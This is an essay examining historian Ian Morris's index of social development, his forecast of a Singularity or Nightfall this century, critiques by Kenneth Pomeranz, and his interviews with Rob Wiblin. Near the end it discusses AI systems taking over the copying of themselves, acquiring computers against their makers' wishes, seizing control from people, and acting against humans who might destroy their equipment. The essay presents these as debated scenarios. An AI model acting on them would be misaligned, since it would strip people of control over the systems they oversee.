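# Ian Morris on the singularity, collapse and the end of history as we know it

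## Ian Morris and his index of social development

Ian Morris (born 1960), a British archaeologist and historian and a professor of classics at Stanford University, argues that the twenty-first century will bring either a transformation of humanity or a collapse of civilisation. He wrote his Cambridge doctorate on burials in early Athens and directed Stanford's excavation at Monte Polizzo in Sicily from 2000 to 2007. He turned from ancient Greece to history on the largest scale only in his forties.

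Morris's first book, *Burial and Ancient Society* (1987), uses graves to trace the rise of the Greek city-state. *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) compares East and West since the last Ice Age and ends with the century ahead. *The Measure of Civilization* (2013) gives the numbers behind that comparison. *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) argues that ten thousand years of war produced larger, safer and richer societies. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) argues that people's moral values follow from how their society gets its energy. *Geography Is Destiny* (2022) tells the history of Britain over ten thousand years.

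In the 2010 book, Morris asks why a few countries around the North Atlantic came to dominate the planet. In *Social Development*, a free e-book that documents the figures, Morris (2010) sorts the existing answers into two camps. "Long-term lock-in" theorists think that culture, climate, resources or beliefs settled the matter in the distant past. "Short-term accident" theorists think that little distinguished the West even in 1800, when lucky breaks gave it fossil fuels. Morris thinks the two camps talk past each other because they study different periods and define their terms differently.

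His own answer is that geography drives the development of societies, but that development also changes how geography affects them. Farming began early in the Hilly Flanks, the uplands around the headwaters of the Tigris and Euphrates, because many plants and animals there were easy to domesticate, not because the people were cleverer than people elsewhere. Once farmers learned to irrigate, the advantage passed to dry river valleys such as Egypt's. Britain's position at the edge of Eurasia gave it little advantage until ships could cross the Atlantic, which is much narrower than the Pacific that China faces. Its coal became far more useful once engineers could turn heat into motion.

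Morris uses "East" and "West" in an unusual way. The West is every society that descends from the farmers of the Hilly Flanks, so it includes ancient Iraq and Egypt. The East is every society that descends from the early farmers between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers.

Morris borrows two words to describe the future. "Singularity" comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for a point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life, and biology and technology merge. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. The novelist Vernor Vinge had written of a technological singularity in 1993. "Nightfall" comes from Isaac Asimov's 1941 story of that name, about a planet with six suns where darkness falls only once in about two thousand years. When it falls, the inhabitants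 go mad and burn their cities for light. Archaeologists in the story have already found the ashes of earlier civilisations.

Morris argues that social development is now rising so fast that this century will lead either to a Singularity, which would change what human beings are, or to a Nightfall, which could drive them extinct. He sees little chance of a stable course between the two.

### Building the index

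Morris defines social development as a society's ability to get things done: to feed and house its people, explain the world, settle disputes, and extend its power or resist other people's. He insists it has nothing to do with moral worth. He writes that modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan, but that this implies nothing about whether its people are wiser or happier.

Morris modelled his index of social development on the United Nations' Human Development Index. In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, Morris (2013) describes how the economists behind the UN index reduced a vague idea to a few measurable traits, namely life expectancy, education and income. For his own index he chose energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. A trait could not depend on cultural taste, which ruled out the quality of art,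 or repeat another trait, and enough evidence of it had to survive.

Morris scores only the most developed region, or "core", of East and West at each date. The Western core moves from south-west Asia to the Roman Mediterranean and eventually to the United States. The Eastern core stays in China until around 1900, when it moves to Japan. The scores start in 14,000 BCE and are a thousand years apart at first, narrowing to a century apart from 1400 BCE.

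For each trait, the society with the highest value in the year 2000 gets 250 points, and other societies, at every date, get points in proportion. The maximum for 2000 is therefore 1,000, though later societies can score higher. Morris weights the traits equally because, like the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who built an index of this kind in 1956, he could find no good reason to favour one.

Energy capture is the clearest example of how the scoring works. It covers food, including feed for farm animals, fuel and raw materials. Americans in 2000 captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, which scores 250 points, so one point equals 920 kilocalories. Foragers at the end of the Ice Age captured about 4,000, or a little over 4 points, and by 8000 BCE the people of the Hilly Flanks had reached 6,000. The Roman core peaked at 31,000, which no later Western core passed until about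 1700. The West captured 38,000 in 1800 and 92,000 in 1900.

Food accounts for very little of this growth. An adult needs at least 2,000 kilocalories a day and cannot eat much more than 3,000 for long without falling ill, and even a modern diet heavy in meat takes only about 10,000 once animal feed is included. The rest goes into heating, building, manufacture and transport. Morris still treats energy as fundamental in *Prosperity in the very long run* (Morris, 2022), which begins from the 2,000 kilocalories without which no one can have any prosperity.

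Morris uses the population of the largest city as a proxy for organisation. Tokyo had 26.7 million people in 2000 and scores the full 250 points, so each point represents 106,800 residents. New York, with 16.7 million, scores 156.37. London, with 6.6 million in 1900, scores 61.80.

Morris bases his war-making scores on factors such as the size, weapons and organisation of armies. The United States in 2000 has the maximum score, and earlier armies score very low by comparison. Morris gives 0.01 points to the bronze-armed Chinese militias of about 1600 BCE and only about 0.12 to imperial Rome at its height.

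Morris scores information technology in two steps. He first estimates what share of adult men had full, medium or basic skills in reading and arithmetic, awards 0.5, 0.25 or 0.15 points for each percent, and adds a score for women as a fraction of the men's. He then multiplies the total by a figure for the speed and reach of the available media: 2.5 for American electronic media in 2000, 0.05 for the telegraph and telephone in the West in 1900, and 0.01 for everything before electricity. With universal literacy, the United States in 2000 scores 100 × 2.5, or 250.

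Morris adds the four traits together and arrives at these totals for the last two dates:

| Trait | West 1900 | East 1900 | West 2000 | East 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 100.25 | 53.40 | 250.00 | 113.33 |
| Organisation | 61.80 | 16.39 | 156.37 | 250.00 |
| War-making capacity | 5.00 | 1.00 | 250.00 | 12.50 |
| Information technology | 3.19 | 0.30 | 250.00 | 189.00 |
| Total | 170.24 | 71.09 | 906.37 | 564.83 |

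The decimals are there because early scores are so small, and they suggest more precision than the method has. (Morris's own running text puts Japanese energy capture in 2000 at 113.04.)

The West leads the index until 541 CE, the East leads from then until 1773, and the West leads again afterwards. Neither theory fits this well, because lock-in theorists have to explain why the East led for twelve centuries, and accident theorists have to explain why the West was ahead for more than 90 percent of the time.

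### How wrong can the numbers be?

Much of the evidence is thin. Reliable energy statistics go back only to the early nineteenth century in the West and to the twentieth in the East. For earlier periods, Morris combines scattered documents with excavated crops, tools and houses, compares this evidence with that from better-known societies, and sometimes checks the result against pollution in ice cores and peat bogs. He admits that this requires "constant guesswork" and that he would probably get different numbers if he started again.

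Morris replies that the useful question is how wrong the scores are. If he has set every Western score 10 percent too low and every Eastern score 10 percent too high, the East still leads for seven centuries after the correction. If he has made the opposite mistake, the West still leads for 56 percent of the period. Errors of 20 percent would invalidate his argument, since correcting them would put one side or the other ahead nearly all the time. But the correction would also put Rome at its height within 5 points of industrial Japan in 1900, which Morris thinks cannot be true.

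Morris rules out large errors because the results would look absurd to a historian, but historians' sense of the plausible also went into the scores, so the test is less independent than it looks. It also addresses only the comparison between East and West. The dips in each region's score matter more for the argument about collapse, and some of them are small. The Western score falls by 8 percent between 1300 and 1000 BCE, when the Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean broke up, which is less than the error Morris allows. The 34 percent fall after Rome, between 100 and 700 CE, is much less likely to be the result of error.

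Information technology is hard to score because clay tablets and the internet have no obvious common unit. Morris considers using Moore's Law, under which the cost-effectiveness of storing and retrieving information doubles every 18 months. Applied strictly, it would push the Western score down to the lowest measurable value before 1970, and he calls it ridiculous to treat the age of the moon landings as having no measurable information technology. He therefore estimates that capacity grew about fiftyfold over the twentieth century. Purely oral cultures score zero by definition. Morris concedes that these scores are more open to debate than the other three sets, but argues that the early numbers are too small to matter, since doubling the multiplier for the centuries of printing makes no visible difference to an ordinary graph of the scores.

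Kenneth Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, turns that defence into an objection. He is a historian whom Morris counts among the leading short-term theorists, and he accepts that an index is worth trying and cannot think of four clearly better traits. But if war-making and information technology hardly register before 1800, the comparison of East and West up to that date depends on the other two traits, mostly energy, which by his account makes up 75 to 90 percent of the total at most dates. The West's 6 percent lead in energy capture in 1800 is worth about 2 points, more than four times what the West earns for all its military progress from 3000 BCE to Napoleon. Pomeranz concludes that for most of history the index comes down to "how much fuel a society burned".

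Energy use is also only a rough guide to what a society can do. Pomeranz grants that the 43-fold gap in energy use between the United States and Bangladesh in 2008 reflects a real difference in ability, but he doubts that Canada's two-to-one lead over Japan or North Korea's similar lead over the Philippines does. Climate, diet, heavy industry and wasteful machinery all raise energy use, and the gaps between pre-industrial East and West were mostly smaller than two to one.

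Pomeranz also objects to the name "social development". Early empires could usually beat stateless peoples in war without giving their own subjects a better life, and hunter-gatherers who burn whole landscapes score almost nothing on the index. He argues that control over an environment has to last, and that "having a big wrecking ball does not constitute control." He would call what Morris measures "power". Calling a society "less developed" rather than weaker can also make its destruction sound like progress. Pomeranz seems right, and Morris could accept the change without giving up much. His disclaimers about moral worth fit "power" better than "development", and both a Singularity and a Nightfall would require power.

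Pomeranz asks why the size of the largest city should count for more than the share of people who live in towns, which rose between Roman times and 1800 while the largest cities barely grew. Morris has a partial answer. He told his New York audience that ancient Rome was a dysfunctional nightmare, but that a city of a million people took more organisation than any earlier society could manage. He accepted that the measure may stop working this century if technology changes what a city is.

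Morris anticipated the complaint about energy. He drew the graph with energy alone and found much the same history, including the long Western lead, the Eastern interlude and the modern surge. He kept the other traits because energy capture merely doubled, by his rounding, in the twentieth century, while war-making capacity grew fiftyfold. That is a fair reason, but including them has a large effect on the modern end of the curve. War-making and information technology both start the century near zero, and the index is built so that each ends it at 250, so together they supply two-thirds of the West's gain over that period. The Western score grows about two and a half times over the century on energy and cities alone, and more than five times with all four traits.

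Pomeranz would replace the single scale with separate indices for periods of medium length. He thinks the book's narrative is worth more than its statistics, and would tell readers to avoid the book if its value rested on the index. Morris can probably accept this criticism when comparing East and West in 1200 or 1700, but it is harder to accept for his forecast, which depends on the slope of the index. Since 1800 Western energy capture has grown sixfold and the full index almost eighteenfold. Morris extends the full index, the steeper of the two, to forecast that East and West will meet in 2103.

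## Evidence from trends and past collapses: why he expects no middle course

Morris reached the date of 2103 by assuming that both scores would keep rising in the twenty-first century as they had in the twentieth. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he described this as projecting the trends "linearly". A literally linear projection does not give that date. Between 1900 and 2000 the West gained 736 points and the East 494. If each gained the same number again by 2100, the West would have about 1,640 points and the East about 1,060, so the gap would grow and the lines would never meet.

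The projection needs constant percentage growth, which makes a straight line only on a graph with a logarithmic scale. The West multiplied its score by 5.32 over the century, or about 1.7 percent a year, and the East by 7.95, or about 2.1 percent a year. If *t* is the number of centuries after 2000, the scores meet when

$$906 \times 5.32^{t} = 565 \times 7.95^{t}$$

This gives a *t* of about 1.18, so on the totals for 1900 and 2000 the two scores would meet around 2118, at about 6,500 points. In 2103, Morris's date, the West would still lead by about 5,070 points to 4,780. Changing the East's 1900 score from 71 to 67 would produce his date. The fifteen-year difference hardly matters on this scale, but the date is sensitive to errors in the scores. An error of up to 10 percent in the East's 1900 score, which Morris allows for, could put the meeting anywhere between 2094 and 2155.

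The height of the curve is even less certain. If Morris extended each of the four traits at its own twentieth-century rate and added up the results, instead of extending the total, the West would reach about 33,000 points in 2100, because two of the traits start from almost nothing in 1900. His figure of 5,000 therefore depends on a choice of method that cannot be settled from the historical record.

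Morris has also given two figures for how large the coming rise will be compared with the whole rise since the Ice Age. In the 2023 interview he said four times as large, but a year earlier, in *#134* (Wiblin and Harris 2022), he said "roughly nine times". The index rose about 900 points from the Ice Age to 2000 and would rise about 4,100 more to reach 5,000 points, so four (or four and a half) is right and nine looks like a slip.

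Morris means the exact year, 2103, as a joke. In a 2010 Carnegie Council talk in New York, *Why the West Rules--For Now*, he called it a "wonderfully ridiculous prediction" and offered to work out the day. He told The Daily Beast that the date was "highly unlikely" to prove correct, but also called constant growth a "highly conservative" assumption, since growth has sped up over the long run. In Prospect, he wrote that if the acceleration since the fifteenth century continues, the East could dominate as early as 2050.

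Morris told the Carnegie Council audience that a score of 5,000 points implies cities of 140 million people and weapons that would make nuclear bombs as outdated as machine guns made muskets. Dividing the 5,000 points equally among the four traits gives roughly that city size, and about 1.15 million kilocalories of energy per person per day, five times the American level in 2000. For information technology, he imagines people with instant recall of everything anyone knows, their brains linked to one another or to a computer.

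By 2023 Morris thought it was a mistake to imagine the future as today's world multiplied by four or five. He told 80,000 Hours that a forager could have understood the idea of an economy thirty times larger, but not that it would mean villages, kings and a life spent ploughing. He expects the 5,000-point world to be just as hard for us to picture.

### The turkey and the trend line

Most historians have been politely unconvinced by this. Morris says the warmest response he gets from colleagues is that it is nice to interest a wider public in history, but that the work is not really serious. He traces this attitude to the nineteenth century, when university historians made archival research the test of their profession and dismissed writers with grand schemes, such as Voltaire and Adam Smith, as amateurs. On that view, historians should say only what the evidence supports, and there is no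 evidence from the future. Historians also have a poor record as advisers to governments, and Morris mentions the invasion of Iraq. He grants most of these objections but thinks people should look for ways to test projections against one another, though he admits that an extrapolation is very hard to test.

Morris defends himself against people who expect the future to resemble the present by telling a story about a turkey. Every morning the turkey goes out nervously, finds its corn and comes to no harm. After more than 300 days it concludes that the yard is safe, and the next day it is killed for Thanksgiving. A wiser turkey would have reasoned from the forces at work. Morris thinks the closest people can come to this is to study long-run trends and what drives or disrupts them.

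The turkey story works at least as well against Morris. A turkey that had plotted its weight since hatching would have seen an upward trend and predicted that it would be much heavier by Christmas. Projecting a growth rate is induction from past experience just as much as assuming that present conditions will continue. Knowledge of the farmer would have saved the turkey, but Morris's figure of 5,000 points isn't based on any knowledge of that kind, because he calculates it from two dates and a ratio.

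Morris argues that growth has accelerated, even though the early evidence is poor, because faster growth among foragers would have left obvious traces. Growth of even 0.1 percent a year multiplies a quantity by about 22,000 over ten thousand years. So growth rates have changed greatly before, and it would be odd to assume that they never will again. This supports uncertainty about the next century more than it supports any particular curve, and Morris's own history includes long periods when the curve turned down.

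### Ceilings and horsemen

Morris explains the downturns by arguing that development creates the forces that undermine it. Larger societies are harder to run and use up more of their land. They trade over longer distances, which spreads disease, and their neighbours copy their methods and become rivals. At certain levels of development, which he calls hard ceilings, these pressures outrun growth unless people find a new source of energy or a new way of organising themselves.

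The most important ceiling is at about 43 points. Rome reached it in the first century CE and Song China in the eleventh. Morris regards both as failed attempts at an industrial revolution. Each had grown about as large and complex as a farming society can, but neither learned to run an economy on fossil fuels, and both declined. East and West both reached the ceiling again in the eighteenth century, and this time Britain broke through it with coal and steam.

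Morris finds that the great collapses share five factors, his "five horsemen": uncontrolled migration, state failure, famine, epidemic disease and climate change. He points out that they read like a list of current worries.

Pomeranz finds the ceiling plausible but "a long way from being demonstrated". The argument for it rests on two cases, and a ceiling can be identified only in hindsight. An earlier downturn in the West, at about 24 points around 1300 BCE, seems to have had social causes, with no comparable limit on energy. The claim that farming societies could not score much above 43 is also close to true by definition, because energy dominates the early scores and people without fossil fuels or electricity could not capture much more of it. Doubling the number of readers might have helped an empire govern its frontiers but would barely have changed its score.

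Pomeranz's most useful point is that Morris combines two separate claims. The first is that a society could not rise above a certain level without a breakthrough, and the second is that a society stuck at that level must soon fall. Pomeranz accepts something like the first for the eighteenth century but doubts the second. If "soon" means within a few generations, the ceiling explains little, because any society will eventually have bad luck or bad rulers. Morris has some evidence, since Rome won its frontier wars in the second century but only postponed its troubles. But his forecast of a Nightfall depends on the second claim, and two empires are limited evidence for it.

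### One experiment with no reserve

Every past collapse has been followed by recovery. Around 1200 BCE, states from Greece to western Iran and Egypt fell, and the region took centuries to recover. Morris says that each peak has been higher than the last, and so has each trough. The falls have become larger in points and more sudden, while recovery has become faster. Europe and East Asia were thriving within fifty years of the Second World War, largely because the war had left North America intact.

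He explains that some part of the world always escaped. Song China could still try a thousand years after Rome fell, and Britain could still try after the Song failed. Today, he argues, all of humanity is part of a single experiment, so if it failed, nobody would be left outside it to start again.

This is Morris's best argument that the next collapse could differ from all the others, but it is incomplete, because a connected world can still suffer very unequally. Pomeranz pointed out that rising seas threaten New York and Amsterdam as well as Dhaka, but the first two have far more money to spend on protection. He thinks Morris is wrong to suppose that everyone will be saved or ruined together. If Pomeranz is right, some regions would survive a climate disaster well enough to serve as the reserve that Morris says no longer exists.

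Nuclear war is harder to contain, and by 2023 Morris ranked it as the greatest threat to humanity, ahead of climate change. He argues that every major shift of wealth and power that he knows of came with massive violence, and that another shift is under way. By his estimate, the great powers now have enough weapons to fight the Second World War in a single day. He also thinks the present resembles the years before 1914, when rivals began to doubt that Britain could still police the world. Climate change does much of its harm more slowly, through hunger, migration and failing states, which leaves more time to respond.

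The 2010 book already treats all-out nuclear war as a man-made equivalent of the worst natural disasters. According to P. D. Jonson's review in the Australian magazine Quadrant, Morris compares such a war to what happened around 10,800 BCE, when a vast icy lake drained into the North Atlantic and shut down the Gulf Stream, bringing on a cold period of 1,200 years. Morris thinks that a similar event in the last few thousand years would have wiped out most of what people had built. Jonson also quotes Morris on the odds: "For Nightfall to win, only one thing needs to go wrong."

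The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, a cut of roughly five-sixths, which is a little less than the 90 percent Morris cites. He takes some comfort from this long decline, but New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its text allowed. The two countries own nearly nine in ten of the world's warheads, and China, which had some 600 by 2025, is building more.

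Even so, civilisation might recover from a nuclear war. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a war might set it back a century, after which growth would resume. Morris answered with the argument about the single experiment. But in the history he documents, societies repeatedly collapsed and then recovered, and he sets that pattern aside because of an unprecedented feature of the present. He may be right to do so. Much depends on whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests in countries that had not been bombed, and ancient history provides no evidence about that.

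### Why not simply carry on?

Morris dismisses the future most people imagine for the next century, which is something like the present with better gadgets. He compares it to the world of *The Jetsons*, the cartoon about a suburban family with a flying car, or of *Star Trek*, which he describes as 1960s Los Angeles moved onto a starship.

Morris argues against a middle course by considering what would happen if technology stopped improving. People would still burn oil and coal, the damage would build up, and governments would keep their nuclear weapons, so the result would be a collapse. To avoid this, people would have to replace fossil fuels and find ways to remove pollution from the air and the oceans, using technology he calls "transformative". He quotes a line from *The Leopard*, Lampedusa's novel about Sicily in 1860, to the effect that everything must change if things are to stay the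 same. He thinks human life will change along with everything else.

The first step is sound, at least for any society that goes on burning fossil fuels. The second proves much less than he needs. A world could transform its energy supply by switching to solar and nuclear power, and clean up its pollution, without merging brains with computers or reaching 5,000 points. Morris makes the middle course look impossible by defining it as standing still, but many outcomes lie between standing still and multiplying the index by five. Repeating the last century's gain in points would take the West to about 1,640, which would be an enormous change but would still leave human beings recognisable.

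Pomeranz proposes another kind of middle course. Morris argues in the book that the rich cannot solve the problem by using less energy, because billions of people are still poor and the population is growing, so the answer must be more energy from cleaner sources. Pomeranz agrees that this may be true in the end, but new sources take decades to replace old ones, and he asks whether conservation could "stretch a hard ceiling a bit" in the meantime. That period would be neither a Singularity nor a Nightfall, and it could last for much of the century.

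Physical limits constrain Morris's upward path but do not rule it out. He points out that every energy system has had a limit that the next one removed. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons worked out how many horses would be needed to match Britain's steam engines, and the country could never have fed them. Morris expects solar power to supersede coal as coal superseded horses. By a rough calculation, nine billion people each using 1.15 million kilocalories a day would need about 500 terawatts, well under 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the ground. If the energy came from nuclear reactors instead, the waste heat would average about one watt per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly a third of the present warming effect of human activity. The planet could supply enough energy for a 5,000-point world, but further growth at the same rate would soon create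 a climate problem of its own.

The more serious challenge comes from people who think growth is already fading. Wiblin put it to Morris that economists typically think technology improved faster between 1920 and 1970 than in the fifty years that followed. Morris replied that they are wrong because they look mainly at the richest countries. Industrial economies slow down as they mature, while their methods spread and produce growth of 10 percent a year in places such as Japan, South Korea and China. That explains why the world as a whole kept growing, but it does not answer the challenge to his forecast. Countries eventually finish catching up, and growth then has to come from new technology. Morris himself notes that China is slowing.

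Morris thinks computing will bring an economic boom but has not shown up in the growth figures yet. Nobody who watched Boulton and Watt demonstrate their steam engine in 1776 could have foreseen a world of seven billion people. That is a fair reason not to read too much into a few slow decades, but it isn't evidence that a boom is coming, because the future was just as hard to foresee for inventions that went on to disappoint.

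Wiblin then gave two reasons why the slowdown might last. First, ideas are getting harder to find. The computer chip industry has had to keep doubling its number of researchers to maintain a steady rate of improvement, because the easy improvements came first. Second, growing wealth used to lead to larger populations, and some of the additional people became researchers. Birth rates are now falling almost everywhere, and Wiblin expects the working-age population to peak within about fifty years.

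Morris conceded that the case sounds reasonable but said that events had "already disproved" it. Even if computers never improved again, he argued, existing ones multiply human effort so much that a shrinking population would not stop innovation. But a fixed multiplier would only delay the slowdown. If the effort needed for the same progress keeps doubling, a tool that makes every scientist ten times as productive offsets a little over three doublings. To avoid the slowdown, machines have to keep getting better at research, or more numerous, faster than research gets harder.

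Wiblin also concluded that whether to worry more about stagnation or runaway change depends on how soon machines can do the work of scientists. AI systems have advanced far beyond the chatbots the two men were discussing in 2023, and this supports Morris's case more than anything in his historical record does. Faster research still wouldn't raise his index by much until it was put to use in factories, power stations and cities, because only one of the index's four traits concerns information.

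## Evidence from evolution and war: what he expects of machine intelligence

Morris's index does not show who would live in a 5,000-point world, and his answer has changed. In 2010 he expected people to merge with their machines. Morris (2011), in *The Next Giant Step for Humans*, an extract from *Why the West Rules*, compares the present with two earlier periods of environmental stress. About 1.8 million years ago, the drying of East Africa's forests apparently helped big-brained newcomers outdo *Homo habilis*. A harsh phase of the Ice Age about 100,000 years ago may have done the same for *Homo sapiens*. Morris suggests that this century's crises could favour a new kind of brain that would "merge man and machine", in which case the five horsemen would speed up the Singularity instead of preventing it.

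This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, where the same crises lead to Nightfall. Harsh conditions change a species over many generations, but the horsemen would do their damage within decades. Linking brains to computers also takes laboratories, chip factories and reliable electricity, which famines and failing states tend to destroy.

Morris said in a March 2015 Stanford News article, *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says*, that culture was beginning to feed back into biology. He said the next hundred years might produce technologically enhanced "post-humans" as far removed from us as we are from Neanderthals, but left open whether that would be progress. In July 2022 he was still telling Wiblin and Harris that human minds might rise to a "great database in the sky" and merge into a single thinking organism.

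In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, published in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, Morris doubted that humans and machines would merge. Researchers had sent crude signals between brains over the internet, but he did not think things were moving toward Ray Kurzweil's plan to scan brains and upload them. Morris dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks a conscious machine would regard itself simply as itself. He doubted that such a machine's main goal would be to make Kurzweil live forever, and thought it might not want to share its existence with us.

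Wiblin gave an engineering reason that seems stronger, because it requires no guess about what machines will want. A human brain can't grow beyond the skull or run faster, so including one in a machine would soon limit the machine. Hybrids could stay ahead only if the whole world suppressed machines without human brains. Wiblin compared the idea to building an aeroplane by attaching birds to it, and Morris agreed that a sparrow does not scale up into a 747.

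Once he gives up on merger, his choice between Singularity and Nightfall becomes less clear. He told 80,000 Hours that extinction was the outcome to bet everything on, since almost every species that ever lived has died out, but admitted that this was a truism. It is also weak evidence about this century. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in any given century is around one in ten thousand. More interestingly, he said that going extinct and turning into something superhuman "start to merge together". If machines replaced us and went on building, civilisation could pass 5,000 points with no human beings left. Nightfall originally meant the loss of civilisation itself, so this outcome would be neither Singularity nor Nightfall.

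Morris also described a quieter future in which machines pursue projects we can't understand and mostly ignore us, as people ignore most horses. He thought he and Wiblin might be surprised by how much stayed the same. This future would be very close, for the people living in it, to the middle course he says is impossible.

Morris said that the more he learned about AI, the more "poorly equipped" he felt to write about it in detail. He would like to see a long-term historian work with AI specialists who could say when the historian had misunderstood the technology. The October 2023 interview appears to be his last extended statement on the subject. His Stanford University profile page, *Ian Morris*, lists no publication later than June 2022.

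### Neanderthals, horses and copies

Morris compares machines with animals because he thinks biological brains are the only available analogy, though a very imperfect one. His bleakest comparison is with the Neanderthals, who probably could not have conceived of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organised a response. He thinks we are fooling ourselves if we expect to do better against machines.

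The Neanderthals show that one intelligent species can displace another without anybody planning it, but archaeologists still argue about how it happened. Morris says that the theory that modern humans hunted them down has lost ground to the theory that modern humans had more genetic diversity and reproduced more successfully. The case also fits badly with his claim that bigger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones, because Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours. The Neanderthals didn't vanish completely, either. Most people outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from them, so the two groups partly merged, an outcome Morris now doubts for humans and machines. And unlike machines, which don't need food, Neanderthals competed with modern humans for the same game and shelter.

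Morris took the horse comparison from Matt Lowenstein, a colleague at Stanford. People domesticated horses about 5,000 years ago, and for most of the time since then horses did very well, at least in numbers. Then the internal combustion engine made them redundant, and Morris says their population fell by more than 90 percent in the twentieth century. That is roughly right for the United States, where the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, but the world still has some 60 million horses.

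Horses are the more useful comparison, because their numbers fell when their owners stopped breeding them, without any conflict between horses and engines. The danger for people would be a loss of economic value, which could happen even if machines weren't hostile to us. But unlike horses, people own property, vote and decide how many machines to build, and the comparison becomes frightening only if they stop doing these things.

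Wiblin put the evolutionary argument more precisely than Morris did. Natural selection requires things that copy themselves, with variations that affect how many further copies they leave. Bacteria evolve this way without being conscious. AI systems already go through something similar, because developers modify a model, keep the version that works best and run many copies of it. Wiblin expects machines eventually to take over the copying. The most common machines would then be those best at acquiring more computers, whatever their makers had wanted. They would not age, and factories could make them far faster than people can raise children.

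Morris thinks machines would also evolve faster than any animal, because they could redesign their successors on purpose. He is less sure that they would want to, since parents might choose exact copies of themselves if they could, and that would be an evolutionary dead end. Wiblin adds that a machine thinking of building a much larger one would have to consider, as we do, whether it would lose control. Both points suggest machine evolution could be slower and more cautious than either man usually assumes.

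Morris also says that machines will "of course" develop some form of consciousness, though we might understand it no better than a tree understands us. He regards consciousness as an adaptation, because an animal that knows where its body ends and the world begins can move and plan better. But an adaptation appears only where something selects for it. Developers select for useful answers, and an AI system may be able to give those without any conscious experience. Wiblin's argument is stronger because it leaves consciousness out.

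The main objection to the evolutionary view is that people decide which systems to train and copy. A commentary from the Hoover Institution argues that the fate of AI will depend on the uses people design for it, and that "we are still driving the story". *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in Science, likewise treats the models as a technology for people to use, not as future agents. Morris accepts that people have some influence over the selection but believes it is foolish to think that nothing else does.

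Dog breeding supports part of each side's argument. By choosing which wolves to keep, people produced a companion rather than a rival, so selection doesn't have to end in competition. But breeders who chose dogs for their looks also produced bad hips and breathing problems that nobody wanted. Companies that select AI systems for high scores can get unwanted traits in the same way, and competition gives them a reason to tolerate some of those traits. The process Morris calls "unstoppable" can be stopped as long as people can still refuse to make another copy of a system.

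### How war made peace

Human history gives Morris more hope than biology does. In *War! What is it good for?*, Morris (2014) estimates that a Stone Age person had a one in ten, or even one in five, chance of dying violently, compared with about 1 percent in the twentieth century, even with two world wars, several genocides and two atomic bombs. Morris (2016), in *Each Age Gets the Bloodshed it Needs*, told a London lecture audience the bad news that violence is an evolutionary adaptation and the good news that people have cut it by 90 percent and know how to go on cutting it.

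Morris argues that war itself brought the violence down. Chimpanzees that win a fight can only kill the losers or drive them away, but human victors can absorb them into a larger society. Its ruler wants the farmers to plough their fields and pay taxes, and feuds get in the way of both, so the ruler threatens to use far greater force against anyone who fights. Thomas Hobbes argued something similar in *Leviathan* in the seventeenth century, and Australian Book Review's *War! What Is It Good For?* sums up Morris's version as "War makes the state, and the state makes peace." But stronger states also fight more destructive wars, which works against the decline in violence.

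Morris calls a war "productive" if it builds a larger and safer society and "counterproductive" if it breaks one up. Many wars were counterproductive. Rome's conquests were productive, but horsemen from the steppes, who could raise cavalry more cheaply than any empire, later helped break Rome up. He told Wiblin and Harris that an age can be productive overall even if only slightly more than half of its wars are.

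The theory is difficult to refute because the assessment of a war depends so much on the period chosen. Morris grants that the First World War looks thoroughly counterproductive by itself. But he judges it differently as part of a struggle from 1914 to 1989 in which an American world order replaced a British one. Almost any war could count as productive if the historian waited long enough for a strong state to appear.

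The size of the decline also depends on what counts as a violent death. Wiblin pointed out that modern governments have killed tens of millions of their own people. Morris includes deaths from famine and disease caused by war, but he would count Stalin's famine in Ukraine and Mao's Great Leap Forward separately, as harms of having powerful governments. He concedes that including them would make the twentieth-century improvement smaller, though still substantial. Leaving them out favours his thesis, since by his own account states strong enough to stop their subjects from killing one another can also starve them.

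Reviewers have objected to both the book's politics and its account of causes. Reason's reviewer, in *Blood and Leviathan*, reads the book as an endorsement of imperialism, and of American global policy in particular. On the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2019), in *No true war is bad?*, found the argument "much stranger" than the familiar claim that war speeds up technology. The reviewer in Prospect's *Book review* (2014) thinks that nuclear weapons alone prevented a third world war. Morris also attributes much of the recent peace to them, but if they were the only cause, ten thousand years of state-building contributed less to it than he supposes.

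### Would stronger machines need to fight?

At the end of the 2014 book, Morris expects machines to continue the trend. People in rich countries rarely use violence because it does them more harm than good. Morris could smash students' heads in with a rock when they tell him he is wrong, but he would lose far more than he gained. He thinks machines will one day be so much stronger than people that attacking them would be as senseless as fighting a modern state single-handed. The machines' intentions would then matter more than ours, and they would not let us fight wars that went against their interests.

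Wiblin answered by pointing to countries that live off natural resources. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its people productive, but one that depends on oil mainly needs an army to hold the wells. He expects human labour to follow the course of chess, where for a few years a person and a computer together could beat either alone, and then the person only added mistakes. Once people contribute nothing to production, machines whose goals differ from people's could take control. European settlers did this in North America, and the country they founded later became fairly peaceful.

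Morris's theory centers on rulers who suppressed violence because they wanted living taxpayers. Machines that could do all the work themselves would have no such motive.

Morris replied by asking what the machines would want that we have. They don't need food, and something with trillions of times our thinking power should be able to collect enough energy from the sun. He doubted that they would want land. He added that people fight over reputation and mates more often than over resources, and nobody knows whether machines would care about reputation. The one exception he could imagine was machines that feared we would destroy the equipment they run on.

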